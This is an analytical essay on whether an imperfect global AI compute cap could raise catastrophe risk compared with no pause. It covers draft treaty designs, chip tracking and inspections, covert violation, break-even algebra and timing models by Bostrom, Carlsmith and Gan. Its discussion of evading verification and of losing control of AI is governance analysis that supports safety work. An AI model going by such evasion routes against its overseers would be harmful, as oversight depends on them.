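# Can an imperfect global AI compute cap make outcomes worse than no pause at all?

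## What a global compute cap is and how it can be imperfect

A global compute cap is a proposed international rule that would bar developers from training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. Its proponents want to pause the development of the most capable AI systems because they fear a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI. A cap could achieve this pause if it covered every country, nobody broke it, it blocked every route to more capable models, and it lasted as long as necessary. A real cap would probably fail to meet at least one of these conditions. It is an open question whether such a cap would still be better than no pause at all, or could be worse.

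### Training compute and why it is the usual lever

Developers train a modern AI model by running software that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, in small steps until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the developers who build them.

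The total depends on how many chips a developer runs, how fast each chip works, how much of that speed the developer manages to use, and for how long:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sixteen H100s, the Nvidia AI chip it uses as a reference, running at 50 percent utilisation. Together they cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, which is enough to reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

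Governments would prefer to limit capability, as would Scher and colleagues, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate against the hardware. More compute has also been the main source of better models in recent years, so the amount of compute is a rough proxy for danger.

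The limit can be enforced through chips because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, and few companies can produce them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate the memory that goes with them. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Scher and colleagues concede, however, that China is developing a domestic supply chain. Installed chips can be detected by their power draw and the size of the building. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Limiting compute is therefore an effective way to control the largest projects but not small ones.

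### What a cap is not

A pause halts the training of more capable frontier models, and a compute cap is one way to impose it. A cap set well above the compute used for current frontier models doesn't pause training until developers reach it, while a cap set below that level also stops work that is already routine.

In a slowdown, development continues at a rate that the parties jointly limit. A ban on building data centres, like the one proposed in a US moratorium bill, limits how much computing capacity exists but lets the owners of existing centres put all of it into one larger training run. A compute cap limits the size of any single training run, while companies may still build data centres and use their chips to run finished models (inference). Some proposals would instead divide capacity by purpose. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo,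 mention a rule that would reserve 80 percent of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20 percent for research and development.

Companies can also pause voluntarily. Such a pause needs no treaty and can start immediately, but the company can end it just as quickly, and it doesn't restrict competitors.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for a global compute cap, with commentary on each article. They are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the current AI race likely to end in disaster. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. They expect that learning how could take decades.

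The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, when the run continues the training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance notice, approved techniques and the written consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want a buffer because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better methods will make a training run of any given size produce a more capable model.

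The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. The two would form its initial executive council, which would act only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body below it. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. States would have a material reason to join, because members could own and manufacture AI chips under supervision, while exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

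The agreement would rely mainly on tracking chips. Within 120 days of its start, every member would have to locate all clusters larger than sixteen H100-equivalents, gather them in declared facilities and hand over a register of them. Members would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to installation. Inside the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, require cabling too slow for training, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declaration. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

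Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they call "normally a bad idea". Their reason is that as algorithmic efficiency rises, reaching the same capability takes less training compute, so a cap on compute alone gradually becomes less effective. Members would therefore have to suppress or supervise work on more efficient general training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. They think governments could verify compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Such testimony would be weaker evidence than a count of chips.

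Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If a state or rogue developer still pursued superintelligence, members could escalate to any other means they have of disrupting the project.

The authors judge that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will is missing. They also recognise that it might fail, because leaders who suspect a covert programme (forbidden development that a member hides) may have to weigh the chance that the programme will succeed against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

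### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Kokotajlo, published a different design in *AI 2040*, usually known as Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, let AI advance under joint supervision in the early 2030s, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. According to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

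Plan A is thus mostly a slowdown, with a pause inside it. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its authors' phrase, a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries scale up slowly. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. No one can say beforehand how capable a system a training run will produce, which is the difficulty that led Scher and colleagues to count FLOP, but small steps should keep any overshoot small. During the pause, developers use the expert-level systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend, while keeping the systems inside data centres built to contain them.

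Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a mechanism similar to the treaty draft's. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, establish where all existing chips are, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Under this arrangement, neither country has to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay and some of the scenario, speaks only for himself in the essay. He thinks China might agree because it shares some of the American worries and because an enforced tie suits the country that is behind. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

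The plans differ on research, computing capacity and duration. Scher and colleagues would forbid members to publish or teach prohibited findings. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter complains that Plan A requires new ideas to be public, and another answers that it still makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Plan A also lets total computing capacity grow, and it has a deadline. Alexander expects any such deal to weaken with age, as political relations sour, hidden chips are put to use and technology improves, so the participants should get what they want from it within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions for as long as the danger lasts. The AI Futures Project lists a longer stop, Plan S, as an alternative and grants in the same discussion that it might even be the better choice.

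### Four kinds of imperfection

A cap can fall short in four ways.

- Some countries stay outside it. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.
- Some members break it in secret. The authors of Plan A expect the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent for a covert programme.
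- Some progress escapes the count. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, then a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over two years.
- The agreement breaks down early. Alexander's example is the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years.

Of the ways a cap can be imperfect, only secret violation involves cheating. Even if every country joined and complied fully, a cap could still let dangerous systems through because developers had learned to build them with less compute. These flaws therefore need different remedies. More inspectors help against hidden chips, but they cannot bring in a country that has refused to join or stop a government from leaving a treaty that allows withdrawal.

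Exemptions open similar gaps, but negotiators create them deliberately. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, and these may include runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Military and intelligence data centres may get lighter physical inspection. A treaty that stopped medical AI would lose support, and armed forces would not open their most sensitive computers to a rival's inspectors. But an exemption lets its holder lawfully carry out runs that are forbidden to others, so an inspector who finds one has not found a violation. The draft's safeguards are oversight by the technical body and a veto for each council member.

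The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left a gap in it on purpose. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but not underground, because the parties could not reliably detect underground tests.

### The situation in late 2026

Some heads of AI companies are now discussing a slowdown. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police".

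Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold talks by November on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named four modest aims: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

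Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but it is a weak source for such a large claim.

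None of these commitments limits training compute, and as of late November 2026 a binding international cap was still only a proposal. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that President Trump, hours before he met Xi, told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that it was "past time" for international frameworks. The United States and China, which would have to open their data centres to each other under a cap, were also in dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American export restrictions and reports that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

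## How to compare an imperfect cap with no pause

No government has tried a global compute cap, so critics who expect an imperfect one to backfire have to argue from premises. Their argument needs three:

1. A cap will probably be imperfect.
2. An imperfect cap does some harm that would not happen without it.
3. This harm is greater than what the cap gains by delaying dangerous AI for a while.

If all three are true, a cap would probably leave the world worse off than no pause.

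A cap is likely to be imperfect. Inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities with full confidence, even at 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to *Is a pause enforceable?*, a paper on treaty verification.

Harms are also easy to name, but they count against a cap only to the extent that the cap increases them. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reproduces a list by Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause. She predicted that illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent hardware abroad, that the least cautious researchers would move to labs elsewhere, and that governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Careless labs exist without a cap too, so the critic has to estimate how much additional dangerous work they would do because of it.

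A cap can be imperfect and do some harm, yet still be better than no pause. Suppose it drives some work into secret labs, which raises the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, but delays everyone else long enough to lower the risk by 8. The overall risk falls by 5 points. To show that a cap is worse than no pause, a critic has to show that it adds more risk than it removes.

### The break-even rule

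A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Let B be the risk of catastrophe with no pause, H the risk if the cap holds, and F the risk if it fails. A cap that holds gains G = B − H. A cap that fails loses L = F − B. If the chance of holding is p, the overall risk under the cap is pH + (1 − p)F, and this is lower than B when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L)

Three made-up cases show how much the answer can vary.

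| Risk with no pause | Risk if the cap holds | Risk if the cap fails | G | L | Chance of holding must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 80% | 30% | 85% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 5% | 4% | 8% | 1 | 3 | 75% |

In the first two rows, a failed cap raises the risk by the same five points. The required chance of holding falls from one in three to one in eleven only because a cap that holds reduces the risk five times as much in the second row. Someone who thinks the race will very probably end in disaster should therefore accept a cap that will very probably fail. Suppose a cap has a 20 percent chance of holding, and take the figures in the 80 percent row. The critic is right that this cap is likely to fail and that its failure would make things worse, but the overall risk is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 85 = 74 percent, which is six points lower than with no pause.

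Someone who thinks AI is already mostly safe, as in the 5 percent row, would need to be very confident in the treaty to support it. This may explain much of the disagreement. David Manheim, who argued for international regulation in the 2023 debate, concluded afterwards that participants differed mostly in their predictions and little in their values. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander quotes Manheim's observation that people who are optimistic about alignment oppose pausing.

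The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. If success gains twice what failure loses, the cap needs a one-in-three chance of holding, whether the risks are 20 percent or 2 percent. People may be able to agree on this ratio without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But the threshold is sensitive to L, which is probably the hardest figure to estimate. If failure raised the risk to 30 percent in the first row instead of 25, the cap would need an even chance of holding.

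In two cases, the chance of success, p, doesn't affect the decision. If even a failed cap lowers the risk a little, L is negative and a cap is worth trying however unlikely it is to succeed. If a cap that holds brings no improvement, no chance of success is high enough to justify trying one. Belrose's position was close to this second case. She thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny, so better inspections would not have changed her mind.

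The value of p also changes over time. *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though the threshold is higher if developers hide their chips well. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a government that applies the rule in the year of signing may get a different answer if it applies it again five years later.

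### Enforcement between none and complete

A real cap would probably stop some developers, slow others and miss a few, and the risk need not fall steadily as enforcement improves. A very weak cap changes little, and only a strong one stops both careful and careless developers. A middling cap may stop the careful developers, who obey it, while the careless ones keep enough chips to continue.

The rule then also requires estimating the risk at each level of enforcement, multiplying it by the chance of ending up at that level, and adding the results. In this made-up example, the risk with no pause is 20 percent.

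| Enforcement achieved | Risk of catastrophe | Chance, forecast A | Chance, forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Middling | 26% | 30% | 40% |
| Strong | 16% | 30% | 20% |
| Almost complete | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall risk | | 19% | 20% |

Under forecast A, the cap is slightly better than no pause. Forecast B moves a tenth of the probability from strong to middling enforcement, which eliminates that advantage. A government that improved its enforcement from weak to middling would also make outcomes worse, even though its cap would be closer to complete.

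Something like the result in the invented table also occurs in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both develop AI. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. The monthly danger rises with capability and speed and falls as safety research accumulates. When both countries race, the model gives a 75 percent chance that the leader's systems cause a catastrophe and an 80 percent chance that either country's do.

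Gan then models a leader that restrains itself while the follower keeps racing. One rule slows the leader's development only as much as needed to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling. It lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Another rule requires the leader's researchers to use a months-old model, which lowers the leader's own risk to 68 percent but raises the global risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when its systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up.

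But in the same model, global risk falls to 29 percent if the leader stops completely for twelve months while continuing its safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries stop. Restraint by one country can be almost as good as restraint by both, or much worse than none, depending on when and how that country holds back, so the number of participating countries is not enough to rank caps.

These results establish a possibility and say little about how likely it is. The rules that backfire are not compute caps, and Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration. They also rest on the first-arrival assumption, that danger from both countries ends once either of them reaches the final level of capability. A two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk on that assumption. If each country's danger continues until its own programme is finished, the figure is 79 percent. (That is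 no evidence that the pause achieves nothing, because the 80 percent for an unrestrained race belongs to the first-arrival version.)

Monitoring also has a threshold. In a game that Gan builds on the model, cheating stops being attractive at the start of the pause once inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. With less monitoring, at least one country would gain by breaking the agreement, so mutual compliance is no longer an equilibrium. If both then advance, they race anyway and also bear the burden of inspections. On Gan's illustrative scale, a race is worth 1.0 to each country, and half the necessary monitoring would reduce that by about 0.43, to 0.57. According to Import AI (2026), *Racing to Ruin* models two competing companies and finds that development eventually stops in every equilibrium if monitoring is precise enough.

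### The theory of second best

Economists have a general explanation for why a partial improvement can make things worse. A monopolist sells less than competing firms would, which is bad for buyers. But if its factories pollute and nobody charges for the pollution, the low output also keeps pollution down. Breaking up the monopoly restores competition, one of the conditions of an efficient market, but may still leave people worse off because pollution rises with output.

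Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described this problem in general form in their 1956 theory of the second best. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them cannot hold, the best attainable arrangement will generally depart from the others too, so meeting as many conditions as possible may not produce the best result, or even an improvement.

The conditions for a perfect cap can interact in the same way. Making the cap last is good advice only if the other conditions hold. If a capable country stays outside, a longer cap gives it more time to catch up, so a short cap may be safer than a long one.

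The theorem implies that an incomplete cap is not necessarily better than no cap, even if a complete cap would be best. It does not show that an incomplete cap is worse than no cap, and it gives no estimate of the harm. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) summarises the original result as showing that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with its context. A critic who cites the theorem against an AI treaty therefore still has to examine the treaty's context.

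Economists also disagree about what to do when nobody can find the second-best arrangement. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that in quite general circumstances it is best to keep satisfying the ideal conditions one at a time, but Lipsey disputes this. If Ng's conclusion also held for AI, it would create a presumption in favour of partial caps.

The mathematics behind the theory of second best also applies outside markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the proof from its economic interpretation and extends it to many other domains. Whether the theory matters for a given problem depends on whether the conditions interact. If each training run carried a separate danger and no developer reacted to the others, every run that a cap prevented would lower the risk, and a half-effective cap would deliver roughly half the benefit. But the worry about AI comes from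 the race, in which one developer's restraint changes what another can gain by going faster.

### Bostrom's list and the "failed pause" reply

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, under the heading "Theory of second best". They are easier to weigh when sorted by cause.

| Cause | Harms on Bostrom's list | Place in the break-even rule |
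|---|---|---|
| The campaign for a pause | People ignore the warnings, nothing happens, and those who gave them lose credibility; governments notice AI's strategic value and compete harder; attitudes polarise and some campaigners turn violent; AI companies and officials close ranks against safety researchers | Outside it, once a government is deciding whether to adopt a cap |
| A pause that is badly timed, badly designed or leaky | It comes too early and people refuse a later one; box-ticking displaces real safety work; development moves to less scrupulous places; a security exemption favours military AI; members cheat or accuse each other of cheating; hardware and algorithms keep improving until a sudden jump | Raises L |
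| A pause that works | Recession and pessimism; longer exposure to existing dangers that better AI might have reduced; a powerful apparatus of control; a temporary halt that becomes permanent | Lowers G |

Bostrom does not estimate how likely or how large these harms would be. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as an alternative to pausing, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The list is good evidence that a pause can do harm, but it does not show that the harm would exceed the gain.

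In an online discussion of the paper, one supporter of a pause dismissed most of the list as straw men. The supporter argued that if work goes underground, the army gets an exemption or a member cheats, the pause has failed, but carrying on is no less risky. The supporter also counted a sudden jump at the end of a pause as a failure, because a successful pause would stop progress in chips and algorithms as well and would last until there was a consensus on safety.

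The reply is right that a list of failures is not by itself an argument against trying. But a government can only choose to attempt a pause, and the attempt may end in any of the ways Bostrom describes. Excluding those failures as "not a real pause" only moves them from one term of the rule to another.

Forecast A from the table above illustrates this. If success means almost complete enforcement, its chance is 20 percent and G is 10 points. The average risk after failure is then 21.25 percent, so L is 1.25 points and the cap needs about an 11 percent chance of success to beat no pause. If strong enforcement also counts as success, the chance rises to 50 percent, G falls to 6.4, L rises to 4.4, and the cap needs about a 41 percent chance. The cap beats no pause under both definitions. The stricter one makes success more beneficial but less likely, and the overall risk stays at 19 percent.

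The supporter also claimed that accelerating would be worse than even a failed pause. This means that L is never positive, which the critics deny, so the claim needs evidence. Manheim offered some in the 2023 debate, arguing that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. According to *Pause For Thought*, one example was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. It is an awkward example, since several signatories were at war with one another eleven years later.

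Harms from a pause that works need a different answer, because they can't be called failures of the pause. The supporter pointed out that governments already control nuclear material without having become a global tyranny. Alexander thinks the fear of world dictatorship is silly, because treaties usually go wrong by remaining unsigned or by not working. Bostrom thinks tight global enforcement could make the halt permanent, as development would have nowhere left to continue, and might lead towards totalitarianism, while loose enforcement would let development go on in the least cooperative states and in covert programmes. If he is right, risk could rise again when enforcement is strictest. He thinks a more limited agreement might avoid some of this, such as one that suspends large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

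### Which baseline, and whose outcome

All of these calculations start from B, the risk with no pause. Companies may show some restraint even without a pause, though people often assume they would race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose their own speed of development without government intervention. In the model, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria when the danger is neither very low nor very high. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing frontier development, so some restraint without a treaty is at least conceivable.

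A cap is harder to justify when the risk without it is lower. In the first case of the break-even rule, the race carried a 20 percent risk and the cap needed a one-in-three chance of holding. If companies would have slowed down by themselves and reduced the risk to 14 percent, G shrinks to 4 and L grows to 11, so the same cap needs a 73 percent chance of holding.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sorts the possible baselines by how dangerous countries believe AI to be and how far apart they are in the race. If both countries fear catastrophe enough, each will pause on its own and a treaty adds little. An agreement helps most in what the paper calls the Trust Game, where each country would rather pause than race, but only if the other pauses too. In another case, the leader would choose to pause while the laggard would still prefer to race. A cap would then bind only the leader, which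 would have paused anyway, unless the laggard could be made to comply.

If the pause could last for generations, the comparison also needs to include dangers other than AI. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, and the chance of extinction or serious decline over the next hundred years at more than 50 percent if nobody ever builds advanced AI. On those figures a permanent halt is the worse choice, although he thought short, well-designed pauses could help a good deal.

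People who agree on every probability may still disagree about whose losses matter. In Gan's game, each country's score combines survival, control over AI and costs. Before the cost of monitoring, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one pauses while the other secretly advances and isn't caught, the cheat scores 3.2 and the honest country 0.6. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent, compared with 40 percent if both race, so the broken agreement is safer for the world than no agreement. But the honest country scores 0.4 less than if both had raced, whereas it would have scored 1.5 more if both had paused. By its own score, it should therefore sign only if the chance that the other side complies is above 0.4 / (1.5 + 0.4), or about 21 percent.

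The score used by whoever is in charge may differ even more. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should. A leader who reasons this way will see less benefit in a cap than the public does.

The comparison also depends on people's age and health. Bostrom counts only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and his timing model usually favours short delays because successful AI might cure disease and ageing. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. For an eighty-year-old, a cap that holds for twenty years may be a loss even if it prevents a fairly likely catastrophe.

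When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he noted that he had set aside the question of what would be best for humanity's long-term survival. The answer to that question could be very different, since he showed in 2003 that, by such a standard, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Including future generations makes a catastrophe far worse whether it follows a failed cap or an unrestrained race, so G and L grow together and their ratio hardly changes. The harm from waiting becomes small by comparison because it falls mainly on people alive today.

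## What delay has to buy

In the break-even rule, G is how much a cap lowers the risk of catastrophe if it holds. Delay alone does not lower that risk. Developers who stopped for two years and then resumed with the same methods would meet the same dangers two years later. A pause is worthwhile only if people use the time to make AI safer or to find out how dangerous it is, and if the benefit of doing so exceeds what is lost by waiting.

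### What people could do with the time

Most supporters of a pause want more time for alignment research. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), mentions other uses too. Governments could prepare society for stronger AI, improve how they make decisions about it, or strengthen the agreement that bought the time. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself.)

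How long the pause has to be depends on what it is used for. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith would have AI systems do much of the work, and thinks a few years of their work could make a large difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that people are not yet intelligent enough to solve alignment, and want to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects this approach to take more than a decade, because the enhanced researchers would still be few and think at the speed of a human brain. Scientists might instead copy a human brain into software, which could run faster, but he thinks the technology is far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

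These plans also need different caps. AI systems that do research need a lot of computing power and must be capable enough to be useful. A cap that allowed too little computing power or capability for that would suit Yudkowsky and Soares's plan better than Carlsmith's.

A pause can also produce information. Bostrom distinguishes work that makes a system safer from tests that reveal how safe it already is. In one version of his timing model, the people in charge don't initially know whether a new system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a 99 percent chance or something in between. A system with a 20 percent risk fails each test 20 percent of the time, and one with a 95 percent risk fails 95 percent of the time. If the risk stayed the same, the first would pass three tests about half the time and the second about once in 8,000 attempts. A system with a 10 percent risk would pass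 all three 73 percent of the time. Such tests can therefore expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to hold back a system that fails.

Waiting has downsides even if every country complies. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases, people it could have saved will die during the pause. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue, and existing AI may make biological weapons easier to build. A pause on training also leaves existing models in use, with whatever risks they carry.

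### Bostrom's model of timing

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The operation may kill the patient, but so may waiting for a better surgeon. He assumes that people alive today, the only ones he counts, have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. A launch with risk x then raises life expectancy when

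(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent.

That version compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long to wait. Leaving aside the value of the years before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400, another year of waiting is worthwhile if

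fall in launch risk during the year > yearly death rate × (1 − launch risk)

The right-hand side is the share of people who would have survived a launch but die during the extra year. He assumes people have 40 years left to live, which implies a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent. With a launch risk of 20 percent, safety research would have to lower the risk by at least 2 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

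Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes low and further waiting adds little safety. Waiting is also hard to justify when progress is very slow, because people die in the meantime while the risk hardly changes. The longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but appreciable. In most of the cases Bostrom tries, the best delay is under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, never launching is best in the model.

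Bostrom makes the model more cautious by giving additional years of life a declining value, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He also tries discounting the future by 3 percent a year, which usually lengthens the best delay because distant centuries count for less. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the best delay, because people are impatient for the improvement.

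The timing of the pause matters as well as its length. Before the final system exists, researchers must study weaker ones and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, with very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a return to the earlier pace. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it. In some, it is best to speed up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

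This counts against a compute cap adopted now, because the cap would add time before the final system exists, and Bostrom expects only moderate progress in that period. But a pause at the end requires a developer to hold back a finished system while rivals catch up, which companies may not manage without an existing agreement. Carlsmith calls preparing the means to stop "building the brakes", and considers the option to stop valuable even if nobody needs it yet.

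Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. Many of the model's results do favour an early launch, because Bostrom counts only people alive today and assumes that success would give them centuries of life. He also shows that the best delay can become much longer if ordinary medicine greatly reduces ageing first, though he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

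### Carlsmith's case for a few years

Carlsmith accepts that waiting does harm but thinks Bostrom overestimates it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, which is less than a third of Bostrom's rate. Carlsmith's figure seems better for short delays, since many people are young and won't die for decades. It is also close to Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. At a launch risk of 20 percent, the lower death rate reduces the safety progress needed to justify another year of delay from 2 percentage points to 0.6.

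Carlsmith also counts future generations, whose interests Bostrom set aside. For them, the main downside of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. He puts that chance at 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent a century. Delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose interests count. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

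Carlsmith's figures also lead him to object to advocates of a pause who would wait for a formal proof of safety no matter how much harm the delay does. If the risk from AI is only 1 percent, even perfect safety research can gain no more than one percentage point, and at his background rate ten years of waiting would cancel that gain. He would prefer to set standards at each level of capability and let development continue when developers meet them. The decision to continue would depend on how much safety another year was likely to add.

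This argument concerns an idealised pause that stops every developer and that governments can start and end rationally. It supports a positive G but doesn't show that a real cap would be worth trying. Carlsmith thinks real restraint could do net harm, for instance by concentrating power or giving up an advantage to authoritarian states. He still supports serious efforts to achieve restraint.

### A formula for the danger

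Gan's model, which an earlier section used to compare different kinds of restraint, puts numbers on G. It begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, the leading country takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The danger in any month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. F is capability, scaled from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with the speed of progress, dF/dt. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the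 distinction between the two dangers.

Gan adds up the monthly dangers to get a total, Λ, and calculates the overall probability as 1 − e^(−Λ). A danger of 1 percent a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Full-speed development by the leader gives a total of 1.39 and a probability of 75 percent.

A year of ordinary safety research adds 1.03 units to S, which multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. During a pause, capability stays the same, so there is no danger from new steps, and the danger from existing models shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. When development resumes, developers pass through each level with more safety knowledge than they would have had without the pause.

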